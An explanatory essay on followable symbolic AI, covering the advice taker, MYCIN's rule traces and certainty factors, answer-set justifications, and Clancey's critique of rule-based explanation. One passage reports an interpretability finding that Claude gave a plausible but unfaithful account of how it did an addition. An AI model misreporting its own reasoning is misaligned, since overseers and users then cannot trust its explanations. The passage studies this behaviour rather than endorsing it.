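# Symbolic AI systems that explain their reasoning and take human advice

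## What is a followable AI system, and what is claimed for it?

Symbolic artificial intelligence is the branch of AI that builds programs out of explicit statements and rules. The statements stand for things people can name, such as a patient's fever or an overdue book, and the program reaches a conclusion by applying rules to them one after another. The best-known symbolic programs are expert systems, which hold a specialist's working knowledge of a narrow field and use it to give advice. Most AI in use today works differently. A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and image recognition, depends on a very large number of numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are right. Nobody can read those numbers as reasons, so the network is called an opaque model.

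A symbolic system's reasoning can be followable, meaning that a person who knows the subject can check each step and say which one they reject. Defenders of these systems add that the same person can then tell the system what to change. People have argued since the 1950s about how much this is worth.

### One decision, made two ways

Take a library that lets readers renew their loans online. A symbolic system for the job might hold two rules:

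1. If another reader has reserved a book, the book is in demand.
2. If a book is in demand, refuse to renew it.

Anna asks to renew a novel, and the catalogue shows that Ben has reserved it. The stored facts and rules make up the knowledge base, and a separate program, the inference engine, applies them to the case. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, the AI researcher Donald Michie (1985) describes this as a cycle. The engine finds every rule whose "if" part matches the current facts, picks one and carries out its "then" part, which may add a fact that makes another rule match. In Anna's case, the first pass adds "the novel is in demand" and the second produces the refusal. If Anna asks why, the system can display the trace, which is a record of the facts and rules it used, in order. Michie thought this was a somewhat trivial but effective way to explain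 a decision. He put any system that could not explain itself in the expert's own terms into a different category of software, however good its decisions.

Anna can now challenge specific parts of the reasoning. Ben may have cancelled last week, in which case a fact is wrong, or he may not want the novel until next term, in which case the fact is right but the first rule is too crude. A librarian who agrees with her can add the sentence "A reservation that starts more than a month from now does not put a book in demand." The first rule still holds in normal cases, but the new sentence overrides it in this one, so the first rule is defeasible. The librarian's sentence is advice, meaning a statement from a person that changes how the system reasons in later cases.

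A numerical model could also refuse Anna's request. Suppose a programmer has fitted one to the librarians' past decisions. It adds 1.9 points if someone has reserved the book, 0.4 for each earlier renewal and 0.02 for each day on loan, and it refuses any request that scores above 2. Anna's novel, which she has renewed once and kept for 20 days, scores 2.7. With only three weights, a patient reader can still see that the reservation added most to the score. But the reservation's weight is 1.9 only because that value made the formula match past decisions, and the formula has no input for the point about next term. The programmer would have to add one, or collect many examples of distant reservations and fit the model again, which could shift all the weights and change decisions about other books.

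A large neural network may have billions of weights, which act through layers of intermediate values that no designer chose or named. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies the model Claude learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### The Advice Taker

The idea of improving a program by telling it things is nearly as old as AI. The American computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), which he presented at a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory that November. Its behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it", and the person making them would need little or no knowledge of how the program worked internally.

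McCarthy concluded from the problem of learning that a program must be able to be told something before it can learn it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, then one of the most impressive learning machines, adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position. McCarthy argued that no scheme of that kind could discover an abstract principle of the game such as "the opposition". A small and interesting change in behaviour can be expressed simply in language, but it has no small and simple counterpart in a network or a piece of machine code.

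The kind of sentence used to give instructions also mattered. Programmers instruct machines mainly with commands, which run fast and assume no prior knowledge. People instruct one another mainly by describing the situation and adding a few words about what they want. Descriptions draw on what the hearer already knows, and the speaker need not spell out their consequences. Their order also matters much less, so the speaker can easily add something later.

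In McCarthy's worked example, McCarthy is at a desk at home, the car is also at home, and the goal is to be at the airport. The program gets sixteen premises. Several state where things are, such as at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home), including that the home and the airport are both in the county. One premise makes "at" transitive, so if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Two rules cover movement. A person can walk between any two points in a walkable place, and a person who is at the car can drive within a drivable place. Home is walkable and the county is drivable. The remaining premises state the goal, connect going somewhere with being there, join two actions into a plan, and tell the program to carry out the first step of any plan that achieves the goal.

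From these the program should deduce eight propositions. The first two are that McCarthy can walk from the desk to the car and can drive from home to the airport. The next two are that the walk would put him at the car and the drive would put him at the airport. The fifth and sixth are that each action leads from one situation to the next, and the seventh is that the two in sequence lead from the desk to the airport. The eighth is do(go(desk, car, walking)), and deducing it triggers the action.

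McCarthy only sketched the hard part, which was how the program would select these sixteen premises from everything in its memory. He tentatively planned to file general statements under the goals they served. A search starting from "want to be at the airport" would then widen to statements about getting to places, and after that to statements about wanting anything at all.

In *Discussion of the Paper*, the record of the exchange that followed, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel assigned the proposal to a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that if "at" means being in the immediate neighbourhood of something, it cannot be transitive, or everything would be next to everything else. He also said that the example ignored time, and that its conclusion did not follow in any serious sense, since it might be cheaper to call a taxi or wiser to cancel the flight. His main objection was that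 a machine storing millions of facts would have to pick out the relevant ones, and he did not believe that any program could do this for any problem whatever.

McCarthy replied that "at" stood for the relation between a place and a part of it, and that the example was there to help people think about kinds of reasoning, not to serve as a practical travel planner. The logic was meant to be faultless, though nobody could guarantee the premises. The two disagreed about complexity. McCarthy held that the toy problem already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that the model would be easy to expand once someone had solved them.

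The quarrel is a good example of followable reasoning. Bar-Hillel read a machine's proposed argument line by line and identified the premise to remove. The taxi objection is also advice, and to use it, a system must be able to withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. Classical logic does not allow this, because an added premise never cancels an earlier result. Researchers began to formalise reasoning that does, called nonmonotonic reasoning, only in the late 1970s. Looking back in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, McCarthy (1990) described the advice taker as "still far from being immediately realizable" and compared the usual way of teaching programs, by altering their code or data directly, to "education by brain surgery".

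### The human window

McCarthy asked what a person must be able to tell a machine, while Michie was more concerned with what a machine's reasoning must be like for a person to follow it. Michie (1982) wrote of a "human window" in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*. Michie and Johnston (1984) used a chess program to explain the idea in *The Creative Computer*, a book for general readers.

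Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out the best move in every position of the ending in which a king and queen face a king and rook, some four million positions, and stored the results in a table. With best play the queen's side nearly always wins. At a congress in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against a program that used the table. They tried many times and could not win, although every position they faced was winning. Players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending, but the program repeatedly separated them. When Berliner and Day asked for the program's strategy, the only explanation available was that its moves came from the table.

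A program that searches ahead through possible moves has the opposite problem. It can print its whole analysis, but that may run to a hundred million positions. Michie and Johnston compare this to the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators made more mistakes because they were given too many alarms and print-outs. The window is the narrow band between a bare table and an exhaustive search where the amounts of stored knowledge and calculation both suit a human mind. Michie and Johnston estimate, with a margin of about half, that a person makes 18 mental discriminations a second and holds seven items in short-term memory.

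They concluded that when a system does something of social importance, its decisions should be "not only scrutable but refutable", and that designers should accept lower performance if necessary, since machines, unlike people, keep getting cheaper. They also denied that a friendly interface or a trace facility would be enough by itself. The program had to solve the problem in concepts that its users share.

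*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) takes a more permissive view of Michie's work, including his later grading of learning programs by whether they can state and teach what they have learned. In this view, a system may use any internal representation, provided that it can communicate the how and the why within the window. This makes a large difference, because an opaque model with a good enough explainer attached would qualify if only the message has to fit the window.

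Nobody has measured the window's edges precisely. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) gives a conjecture about programs made of logical rules. If a program has *n* rules, built from *m* templates and *p* named relations, with at most *j* conditions in each rule, there are at most $m^n p^{(1+j)n}$ possible programs. The conjecture is that for any group of readers, once this number passes some limit, some of them no longer understand the program. With two templates, five relations and two conditions, one rule gives 250 possibilities and three rules give more than 15 million. If the conjecture is right, even quite short programs can fall outside the window.

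### Followable, faithful, persuasive, correct

People often call an explanation "good" without saying what they mean. An explanation is followable if a knowledgeable person can check its steps, faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and persuasive if it leads people to accept the output. Correctness is a property of the output rather than the explanation.

An explanation can be convincing without being faithful to how the system reached its answer, as Claude's arithmetic shows. When Anthropic's researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, the other fixes its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. That explanation is easy to follow and most people would find it convincing, but it doesn't match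 the procedure the researchers found. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately. Their account of the two paths may be incomplete, because their tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts.

Baskar and colleagues discuss an X-ray system in which neural networks estimated how likely various signs were in each image, and a decision tree, a branching series of explicit tests, used the estimates to decide whether the patient had Covid-19. For one image, the explanation listed the tests along the path to "not Covid", starting with a low probability of air-space opacification, a clouding of the lung. A senior radiologist objected that it left out an opacification in the right upper lobe that was consistent with Covid. The explanation was faithful to the tree's reasoning, and the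 radiologist could follow it well enough to find fault with it at once. But it failed to persuade, and rightly so if the radiologist had read the image well. It also could not show why the network had scored the clouding so low, because it listed only the tree's tests.

### The case for symbolic systems

*Explaining Explaining* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2024) argues for symbolic reasoning about as strongly as any recent work. According to the paper, much research on explainable AI has quietly redefined its goal. This research produces post-hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after an opaque model has given its output and which need not be the actual reasons for that output. The paper also argues that researchers on human-centred explanation have identified what users need but cannot supply it while they stay committed to machine learning. It concludes that generative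 AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable", though Anthropic's partial tracing of Claude casts some doubt on whether they will remain so.

They want explanations for reasoning and decisions in critical work, where a person bears the final responsibility. They don't want them everywhere, since people happily use search engines and satellite navigation without any, and asking a robot how it keeps its balance would be pointless. They build hybrid agents, in which a knowledge-based layer interprets, reasons and decides while machine learning handles perception and movement. Language models help only where no one needs an explanation or where errors would do little damage.

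In the demonstration, a man named Danny asks two simulated robots, a ground vehicle and a drone, to find the keys he lost in his apartment. Panels on the screen show how the vehicle has interpreted the request, what is on its agenda and, in plain English, how it is reasoning. The preconditions of its plan for finding a lost object include having the object's type, its appearance and the place where it was last seen. Only the type is already settled, so the vehicle asks Danny about the other two in turn before the search starts. When it finds the keys, it tells the drone they are north of the couch and tells Danny they are behind it. A viewer can connect each question and report to a line in the trace.

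The demonstration shows that such traces are possible but does not measure what anyone learned from them. Nirenburg and colleagues concede that the panels leave out everything controlled by machine learning, including how the robots move about a room, and that tailoring explanations to a particular listener is still difficult.

Their argument runs together four claims that need separate evidence:

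1. *The explanations of symbolic systems are faithful.* A trace lists the rules that the engine applied, so it ought to give the real reasons. Researchers can test this by comparing the account with the computation, for instance by removing a rule that the trace cites and running the case again.
2. *People can understand them.* This does not follow from faithfulness, because a complete trace may be far too long or may assume knowledge that the reader lacks. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, call the early expert systems inherently explainable, yet note that their traces typically took no account of the user's context. Baskar and colleagues suggest some signs of understanding: a person confirms the explanation, refutes it, or performs better after seeing it.
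3. *People can correct them.* This is McCarthy's promise. The test is whether someone with little knowledge of the program can state a correction and find that later cases change as intended, without damage to the rest.
4. *People decide better with them.* Here the comparison has to be between people who get a recommendation with its reasons, people who get the bare recommendation and people who work alone. It has to include cases in which the system is wrong, since a clear and convincing explanation could also encourage overreliance, the acceptance of a recommendation that the person ought to have rejected.

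## How does a rule-based system explain a conclusion?

Whether symbolic systems explain their reasoning faithfully depends on what their traces contain. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, is a good test case because its builders published its rules, how it kept records and the explanations it printed. A team at Stanford University wrote it to advise physicians on serious bacterial infections, first blood infections and later meningitis. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected the project's papers in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*.

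A physician at a terminal answered roughly fifty questions about a patient, and MYCIN then printed the likely organisms and a treatment. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The program lists four possible organisms and recommends one drug, gentamicin, that covers them all, with a dose and a warning to adjust it if the kidneys fail. The physician could respond to any question by typing WHY instead of an answer.

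### One rule in two forms

MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Rule 009 concerns *Neisseria*, a group of bacteria that includes one cause of meningitis. Its two conditions use routine laboratory results. A Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative, and morphology is their shape, so a coccus is round and a rod is elongated. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print the rule both in the programming language LISP, which the computer ran, and in the English that physicians saw:

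| Part | Coded form | English form |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | The gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
| Condition 2 | `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)` | The morphology of the organism is coccus |
| Conclusion | `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` | There is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity of the organism is Neisseria |

CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is considering. TALLY is the combined certainty of the two conditions, and 800 is the strength of the rule on a scale that runs to 1,000. The English version shows this strength as .8.

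The programmers built MYCIN's rules from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function a fragment of English with blanks in it. To print a rule, MYCIN fits these fragments together. It chooses the phrase "strongly suggestive" for rules with a strength of .8 or above, "suggestive" for .4 up to .8, and "weakly suggestive" for anything lower. Because the text comes from the same code that the inference engine runs, anyone who changes a rule also changes its explanation, which is the main reason to expect MYCIN's explanations to be faithful.

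The argument covers only the rules, because MYCIN cannot read the code of its own inference engine. The programmers put their knowledge of how the engine picks and abandons rules into separate routines, one for each type of question a user might ask. If someone changed the engine without updating these routines, MYCIN would still print the rules correctly, but its explanation of why it had skipped one could be wrong. The procedure for choosing a drug also began as ordinary LISP code. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the MYCIN book, William Clancey worked on turning it into rules so that the explanation routines could access it.

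### From goal to subgoal

The library program that refused Anna's renewal started from the facts and worked forward to a decision. MYCIN mostly uses backward chaining, which starts from a question and looks for rules whose conclusions would answer it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* follows the opening of a consultation. The top rule, Rule 092, leads to a treatment if the patient has an organism that requires therapy. To test that condition, the engine looks for rules that conclude this and finds Rule 090, which applies if the organism is causing significant disease. Whether the disease is significant becomes a subgoal, and five rules bear on it. One of them, Rule 038, concludes that an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule determines where a culture came from, so the program asks the physician.

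The program applies its rules through two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, which call each other. MONITOR takes a rule and checks its conditions in order. When it needs a value that is not on record, it calls FINDOUT, which gathers every rule that could supply the value and passes each one back to MONITOR. For a value that a laboratory would report, FINDOUT asks the physician first and uses the rules only if the physician does not know. For a matter of judgement, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tries the rules first. As soon as one condition fails, MONITOR drops the rule, so the program does not ask questions needed only for the remaining conditions.

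MYCIN asks almost every question because some rule needs the answer to reach a goal, and the program can display that reason. The exceptions are a few basic questions that it asks as soon as a new culture or organism comes up. The team added these because physicians were annoyed when the basic questions did not come first.

MYCIN records all this in a history tree. Each entry in the tree is a goal, together with the questions and rules the program used to pursue it. For each rule, the entry shows whether it succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. When a rule creates a subgoal, the subgoal goes underneath. Scott and colleagues print part of a tree, which in outline looks like this:

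- Identity of Organism-1: question 7; Rule 009 failed; Rule 003 succeeded
  - Gram stain of Organism-1: question 11; no rules
  - Category of Organism-1: Rule 037 succeeded
    - Whether the patient caught the infection in hospital: question 15; no rules

The printed tree shows Rule 009, the *Neisseria* rule, failing at its first condition, the Gram stain. But the organism in the accompanying dialogue is a gram-negative rod, so the rule should have failed at its second condition, the shape. This is probably a mistake in the illustration. A reader can catch it because the entry shows which condition failed, and that is easy to compare with the facts.

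### Certainty factors

The physicians who supplied the rules used phrases such as "lends credence to", and few of their rules were certain. The team therefore attached a number called a certainty factor to each rule and each stored value. It runs from −1, for something definitely false, to 1, for something definitely true, and 0 means that the evidence points neither way. The arithmetic for supporting evidence has three steps:

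1. *Take the minimum over the conditions.* If a rule has two conditions with certainties of 1.0 and 0.7, the result is 0.7.
2. *Multiply by the strength of the rule.* For a rule of strength 0.8, this gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
3. *Combine the result with any other support for the same conclusion.* Two positive values *a* and *b* combine as $a + b(1-a)$. If a second rule gives 0.3, the total is 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.692.

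In the third step, each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining distance to certainty, here 30% of 0.44. The order of the rules does not affect the total, which cannot exceed 1. A condition counts as true only if its certainty is above 0.2, a threshold the team chose from experience to keep the program from following weak leads.

MYCIN at first had trouble handling evidence against a conclusion. It added up the support and the opposition separately, then subtracted the opposition from the support. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter in the book, explains that eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just below the threshold. From about 1977, the program combined a positive and a negative value by dividing their sum by one minus the smaller absolute value. With the same figures,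 this gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99.

Users could see the totals build up. In one consultation, the user suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3. When the user later asked how the program had identified the organism as *E. coli*, it listed three rules, with running totals of 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The totals imply that the last rule contributed about 0.42, since 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.45 is about 0.74.

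A person can check the arithmetic of certainty factors, but it may still be unsound. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that much of the scheme is ordinary probability theory with an unstated assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent. The scheme can also rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. Under the definition Adams used, a positive certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. The doubt about the first disease falls from 0.2 to 0.1, which gives 0.5. The doubt about the second falls from 0.8 to 0.2, which gives 0.75, so the less probable disease gets the higher score.

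Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, traces the problem to the assumption that each rule can stand alone. This assumption holds in logic, where two parallel lines never meet, however we learned that they are parallel and whatever else we know. It can fail when evidence is uncertain. If radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths, the certainty-factor model counts three pieces of evidence, even when all three reports come from a single source.

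Heckerman's other example is a burglar alarm. Two neighbours telephone Mr Holmes to say that his alarm is ringing, and a rule of strength 0.99 leads from the alarm to a burglary. Then Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. He should now think a burglary less likely, but in the rule system the earthquake makes the alarm more certain, which makes the burglary more certain. Adding a rule that counts earthquakes as evidence against burglary would not help, because it would also apply when nobody had heard an alarm. To get every case right, the system would need a separate rule for every combination of observations. Heckerman instead recommends belief networks, which are diagrams of what depends on what, with probabilities attached.

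This objection matters because people can follow MYCIN's reasoning one rule at a time only if each rule makes sense alone. A physician could approve every rule in a trace and still receive a misleading number because of how the rules interact. The numbers can also be hard to interpret. The rule that suggests *Pseudomonas* in burn patients has extra weight because that organism is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. A physician who sees only the number cannot tell how much of it reflects danger and how much reflects probability.

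The team defended the scheme on practical grounds. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the strengths of the rules to coarser scales. When they allowed only multiples of 0.2, the list of likely organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, most conclusions came from a single rule, and one drug often covered several organisms. The test was small, and it showed that the advice did not depend on precise numbers, not that the numbers were right. Adams thought the scheme would do worse in many other fields.

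### WHY and HOW

The explanation commands developed from a debugging tool. Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in LISP, and the team realised that an English version would partly justify to a physician each question the program asked. In 1973 the MIT researcher Anthony Gorry argued that a medical program should identify the steps and facts behind a deduction so that an expert could correct them. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, added HOW and built the history tree while working on TEIRESIAS, a program that let experts correct the rules.

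Scott and colleagues print a dialogue that begins at question 15, where MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The user types WHY. The program first restates this as a full question, since "why" could mean several things. It then goes up one level in the history tree, from the hospital question to the organism's category, and prints Rule 037, which connects the two. The rule shows the user why MYCIN asked the question and what would follow from the answer. MYCIN has already established three of the rule's conditions, that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). The fourth, that the infection did not start in hospital, is still open. If it holds, there is evidence of strength .8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

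A second WHY goes up another level, from the category to the identity of the organism, and produces Rule 003, which compares the organism with the members of its category. If the sample came from a sterile source, as it did here, and the organism matches a member in oxygen use and growth pattern, there is evidence of strength .9 that the organism is that member. By repeating WHY, the user can reach the top goal.

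The HOW command moves down the tree. Each line of an explanation has a number, so the user can type HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN looks up the entry for that goal and reports that Rule 027 gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (able to live without oxygen). If the user then types HOW 1.1 to ask about the Gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so", because that entry has no rules under it, only the user's answer to question 11. The user can correct a mistaken answer by typing CHANGE and the question number.

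Neither command explains why a rule is medically justified. The dialogue shows that MYCIN uses the place of infection to work out the category, but gives no medical reason for doing so. This gap became central to Clancey's criticism of MYCIN's rules.

### Why a conclusion is missing

People often want to know why a program did not reach the answer they expected. To explain this, MYCIN finds every rule that could have produced the missing conclusion, then checks the history tree to see what stopped each one.

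In one printed example, the user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. Only Rule 033 could have led to the conclusion that the organism was streptococcus. The rule's second condition requires the organism to be a coccus, and MYCIN had already recorded that it was not, so the program never tried the rule. The user then asks why the organism is not a coccus. MYCIN replies that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

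A program may also leave a rule unused because no goal required it, or because using it would make the reasoning circular. When a user asks why MYCIN did not use Rule 112 to identify an organism, the program offers to show the loop. The search for the identity had led to Rule 021, then Rule 005, then Rule 031. Rule 031 needed the organism's category, but Rule 112 could supply the category only if the program already had the identity.

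Sometimes a user's question contains a mistake. If the user asks why MYCIN did not conclude that an organism is *E. coli* when it did, the program explains how it reached that conclusion.

These answers cover only the rules in the knowledge base. If it has no rule for an unusual presentation of streptococcus, the program can list the rules that failed, but only someone who knows the subject will notice that one is missing. MYCIN also processed English crudely. It matched typed questions against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of some 1,400 words, and it didn't keep track of the conversation. The team later found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew.

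### Justifications in modern logic programming

WHY and HOW soon appeared in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules. A later approach, answer set programming, suits defeasible rules because a rule can use "not" to mean "there is no evidence that". The output is an answer set, a collection of conclusions that satisfies all the rules and contains only what the rules support.

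Most answer set solvers keep no record of how a conclusion follows from the rules, even when the rules are readable. They replace every variable with every value it could take, then search for a combination of statements that fits, and return the complete answer set. *CASPR* (2021), which describes a conversational program, lists the missing record among the main problems with such solvers, along with the huge size that programs can reach once the variables are replaced. The system s(CASP) avoids both problems by working backwards from a question, as MYCIN did, and visiting only the rules it needs. The path it takes forms a proof tree, which serves as the justification.

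The library's rules make a short program of this kind:

```
reserved(atlas, carla).
reserved(novel, ben).
distant(novel, ben).

in_demand(Book) :- reserved(Book, Reader), not distant(Book, Reader).
refuse(Book) :- in_demand(Book).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the comma between conditions means "and". The first three lines are facts, and `distant` marks a reservation that starts more than a month from now. If someone asks whether the library should refuse to renew the atlas, the proof tree, put into English, is:

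- The library refuses to renew the atlas, because
  - the atlas is in demand, because
    - Carla has reserved the atlas, and
    - there is no evidence that Carla's reservation is distant.

The last line shows what could overturn the decision. If a librarian adds `distant(atlas, carla)`, the program will no longer conclude that the atlas is in demand.

The same method can justify a negative answer. To show that there is no reason to refuse the novel, s(CASP) must prove that every way of reaching a refusal fails. Only one rule leads to a refusal, and it requires the book to be in demand. The novel's only reservation is Ben's, which is distant, so the rule does not apply. s(CASP) proves the absence of a conclusion as it proves anything else, so it does not need a special routine like the one MYCIN used to explain a missing conclusion.

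Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, designed these trees for people who know the subject but not the programming language. They translate the justifications into natural language and aim to make them minimal. A minimal justification is shorter than MYCIN's history tree, partly because it leaves out rules that the program tried without success. *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014) builds its trees from individual statements and contrasts them with an earlier method for biomedical questions, which puts whole rules at each point in the tree.

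The structure of such a tree comes from the proof, but the programmer chooses the wording. The library program does not check that `distant` means "more than a month from now". If one librarian uses it for any reservation that starts next week, the tree will still show every step the program took, but a reader who trusts the English will misunderstand the decision.

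## Why can a complete trace still fail to explain?

In the late 1970s William Clancey wrote GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. GUIDON, which was running by early 1979, took a case that MYCIN could solve, let a student ask for data and propose a diagnosis, and compared the student's reasoning with the rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey recalls his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanation facility could do for a student. Reusing the rules for teaching had looked simple, because they came from experts and MYCIN could already display them in response to WHY and HOW.

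*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes one session as pivotal. GUIDON asked which organisms might be infecting a 34-year-old patient. The student suggested *Neisseria*, citing the patient's age, and GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for it. MYCIN did have a rule connecting *Neisseria* with patients between 15 and 55, but it had not drawn the conclusion because it had not yet settled the rule's other conditions. GUIDON could not identify which condition mattered medically.

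A rule's form does not show why each condition is there. One MYCIN rule, for example, suggests the bacterium *Diplococcus* if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition has no medical connection with the organism. It is there to stop the program from asking whether a small child drinks.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey's favourite example was a much shorter rule: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." (His later accounts put the limit at 7.) In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls writing an essay about this rule in April 1975, three months after he joined the project. He understood every word in the rule but could not see why it was correct.

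MYCIN has a rule against giving tetracycline to young children. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation, and permanently discolours the teeth, which people do not want. MYCIN contains none of this reasoning. Its trace would show the child's age, the rule and the decision to withhold the drug, which would be a complete and faithful record of what the program did but would not include the reason for the rule.

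A physician who knows the reason for the rule can also tell when to break it. If tetracycline is the only drug available and the infection could kill the child, treating the infection matters far more than avoiding discoloured teeth. With only the trace, the physician can confirm that the rule applied but has no basis for deciding whether it should have.

The experts had not withheld their reasons for the rules. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. The steps between a child's age and the choice of drug are the same in every case, so physicians don't need to go through them each time. A full justification also has no natural end. Justifying the age rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds, though most people are satisfied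 once they hear about the drug's effect on teeth.

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey concluded that MYCIN's rules depended on three kinds of knowledge that the program did not contain:

- *Support* is the justification for a rule. For tetracycline, it consists of the chemistry and the dislike of discoloured teeth.
- *Structure* is the set of categories that organise the facts and conclusions. A patient's age belongs with pregnancy among the patient factors that can rule out a drug.
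- *Strategy* is the procedure for deciding which rules to consider and when. A physician thinks about tetracycline and age when choosing a treatment, not when a four-year-old comes through the door.

The knowledge base had so little structure that it never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The lack of strategy showed in the order of MYCIN's questions. In one consultation, the program asked about alcoholism and, four questions later, about removal of the spleen. Both questions bear on *Diplococcus*, but the three in between were about a different organism. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If a student had asked why the question about alcoholism came before the one about the spleen, the faithful answer would have been that its rule had a lower number.

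When no rule covers a case, experts can reason from support, the knowledge that justifies the rules. Clancey mentions a type of fungal meningitis that appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the valley where the fungus lives, because unusual winds had carried it to them. A physician who understands how the infection spreads can make sense of this, but MYCIN had no rule for it. The missing knowledge also made MYCIN harder to correct. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reports that people who had not written the original rules had difficulty modifying them.

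### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, starting with the strategy. In 1980 they recorded interviews and classes with Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. Beckett's advice contained few medical terms. He told students to ask general questions early and to consider both common causes and serious ones that might be rare.

The team turned this advice into 75 metarules, which are rules about how to use other knowledge, and grouped them into 29 tasks. No metarule mentions a disease. One metarule has the program pursue any unusual causes of its current hypothesis. For bacterial meningitis, it looks up the organisms filed as unusual causes and considers each in turn. Because the medical facts are separate from the procedure, NEOMYCIN can answer WHY by describing its current goal, such as testing a particular hypothesis.

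NEOMYCIN supplied strategy and structure but mostly left out support, which Clancey called a "bottomless pit". A smaller demonstration program attempted to supply support for MYCIN's 40 rules on bacterial meningitis by relating each rule to the usual course of an infection. It explained, for instance, that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences.

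At MIT, William Swartout worked on support directly. He started with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Like MYCIN, it produced explanations by translating its own code into English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes informal trials in 1979 in which medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud. The program could answer users who asked how it had calculated a figure, but not those who asked why the dose should be reduced at all. One user was unsure whether kidney function that was poor but steady counted as "stable".

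Swartout compared the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had needed the medical reasons to write the code, but the code ran perfectly well without them. His solution, XPLAIN, was to have a computer write the advisor and keep a record of its reasons. It worked from two sources:

1. *A model of causes and effects.* Low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. High calcium has the same effect, and so does too much digitalis.
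2. *General principles of treatment.* One principle is that if a patient has a condition that can cause the same danger as the drug, the dose should be lower.

XPLAIN searched the model for everything that matched the principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each. When a user later asked why the advisor had asked for the potassium level, XPLAIN could trace the question back to the principle and print the causal argument. The old program could print only that it was checking sensitivities as a step towards starting therapy.

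XPLAIN can justify only what its causal model covers, and someone has to supply that model. Swartout also did not address the confusion about words such as "stable", which is a problem for any system whose programmer chooses the terms.

### Clancey's second thoughts

In 1993, Clancey still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was sound, but he had changed his mind about support, the justification for a rule. He now saw it as a record of why people had designed the rule that way, including what had gone wrong with earlier versions, rather than as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He also thought changing circumstances could produce many arguments for or against the same rule.

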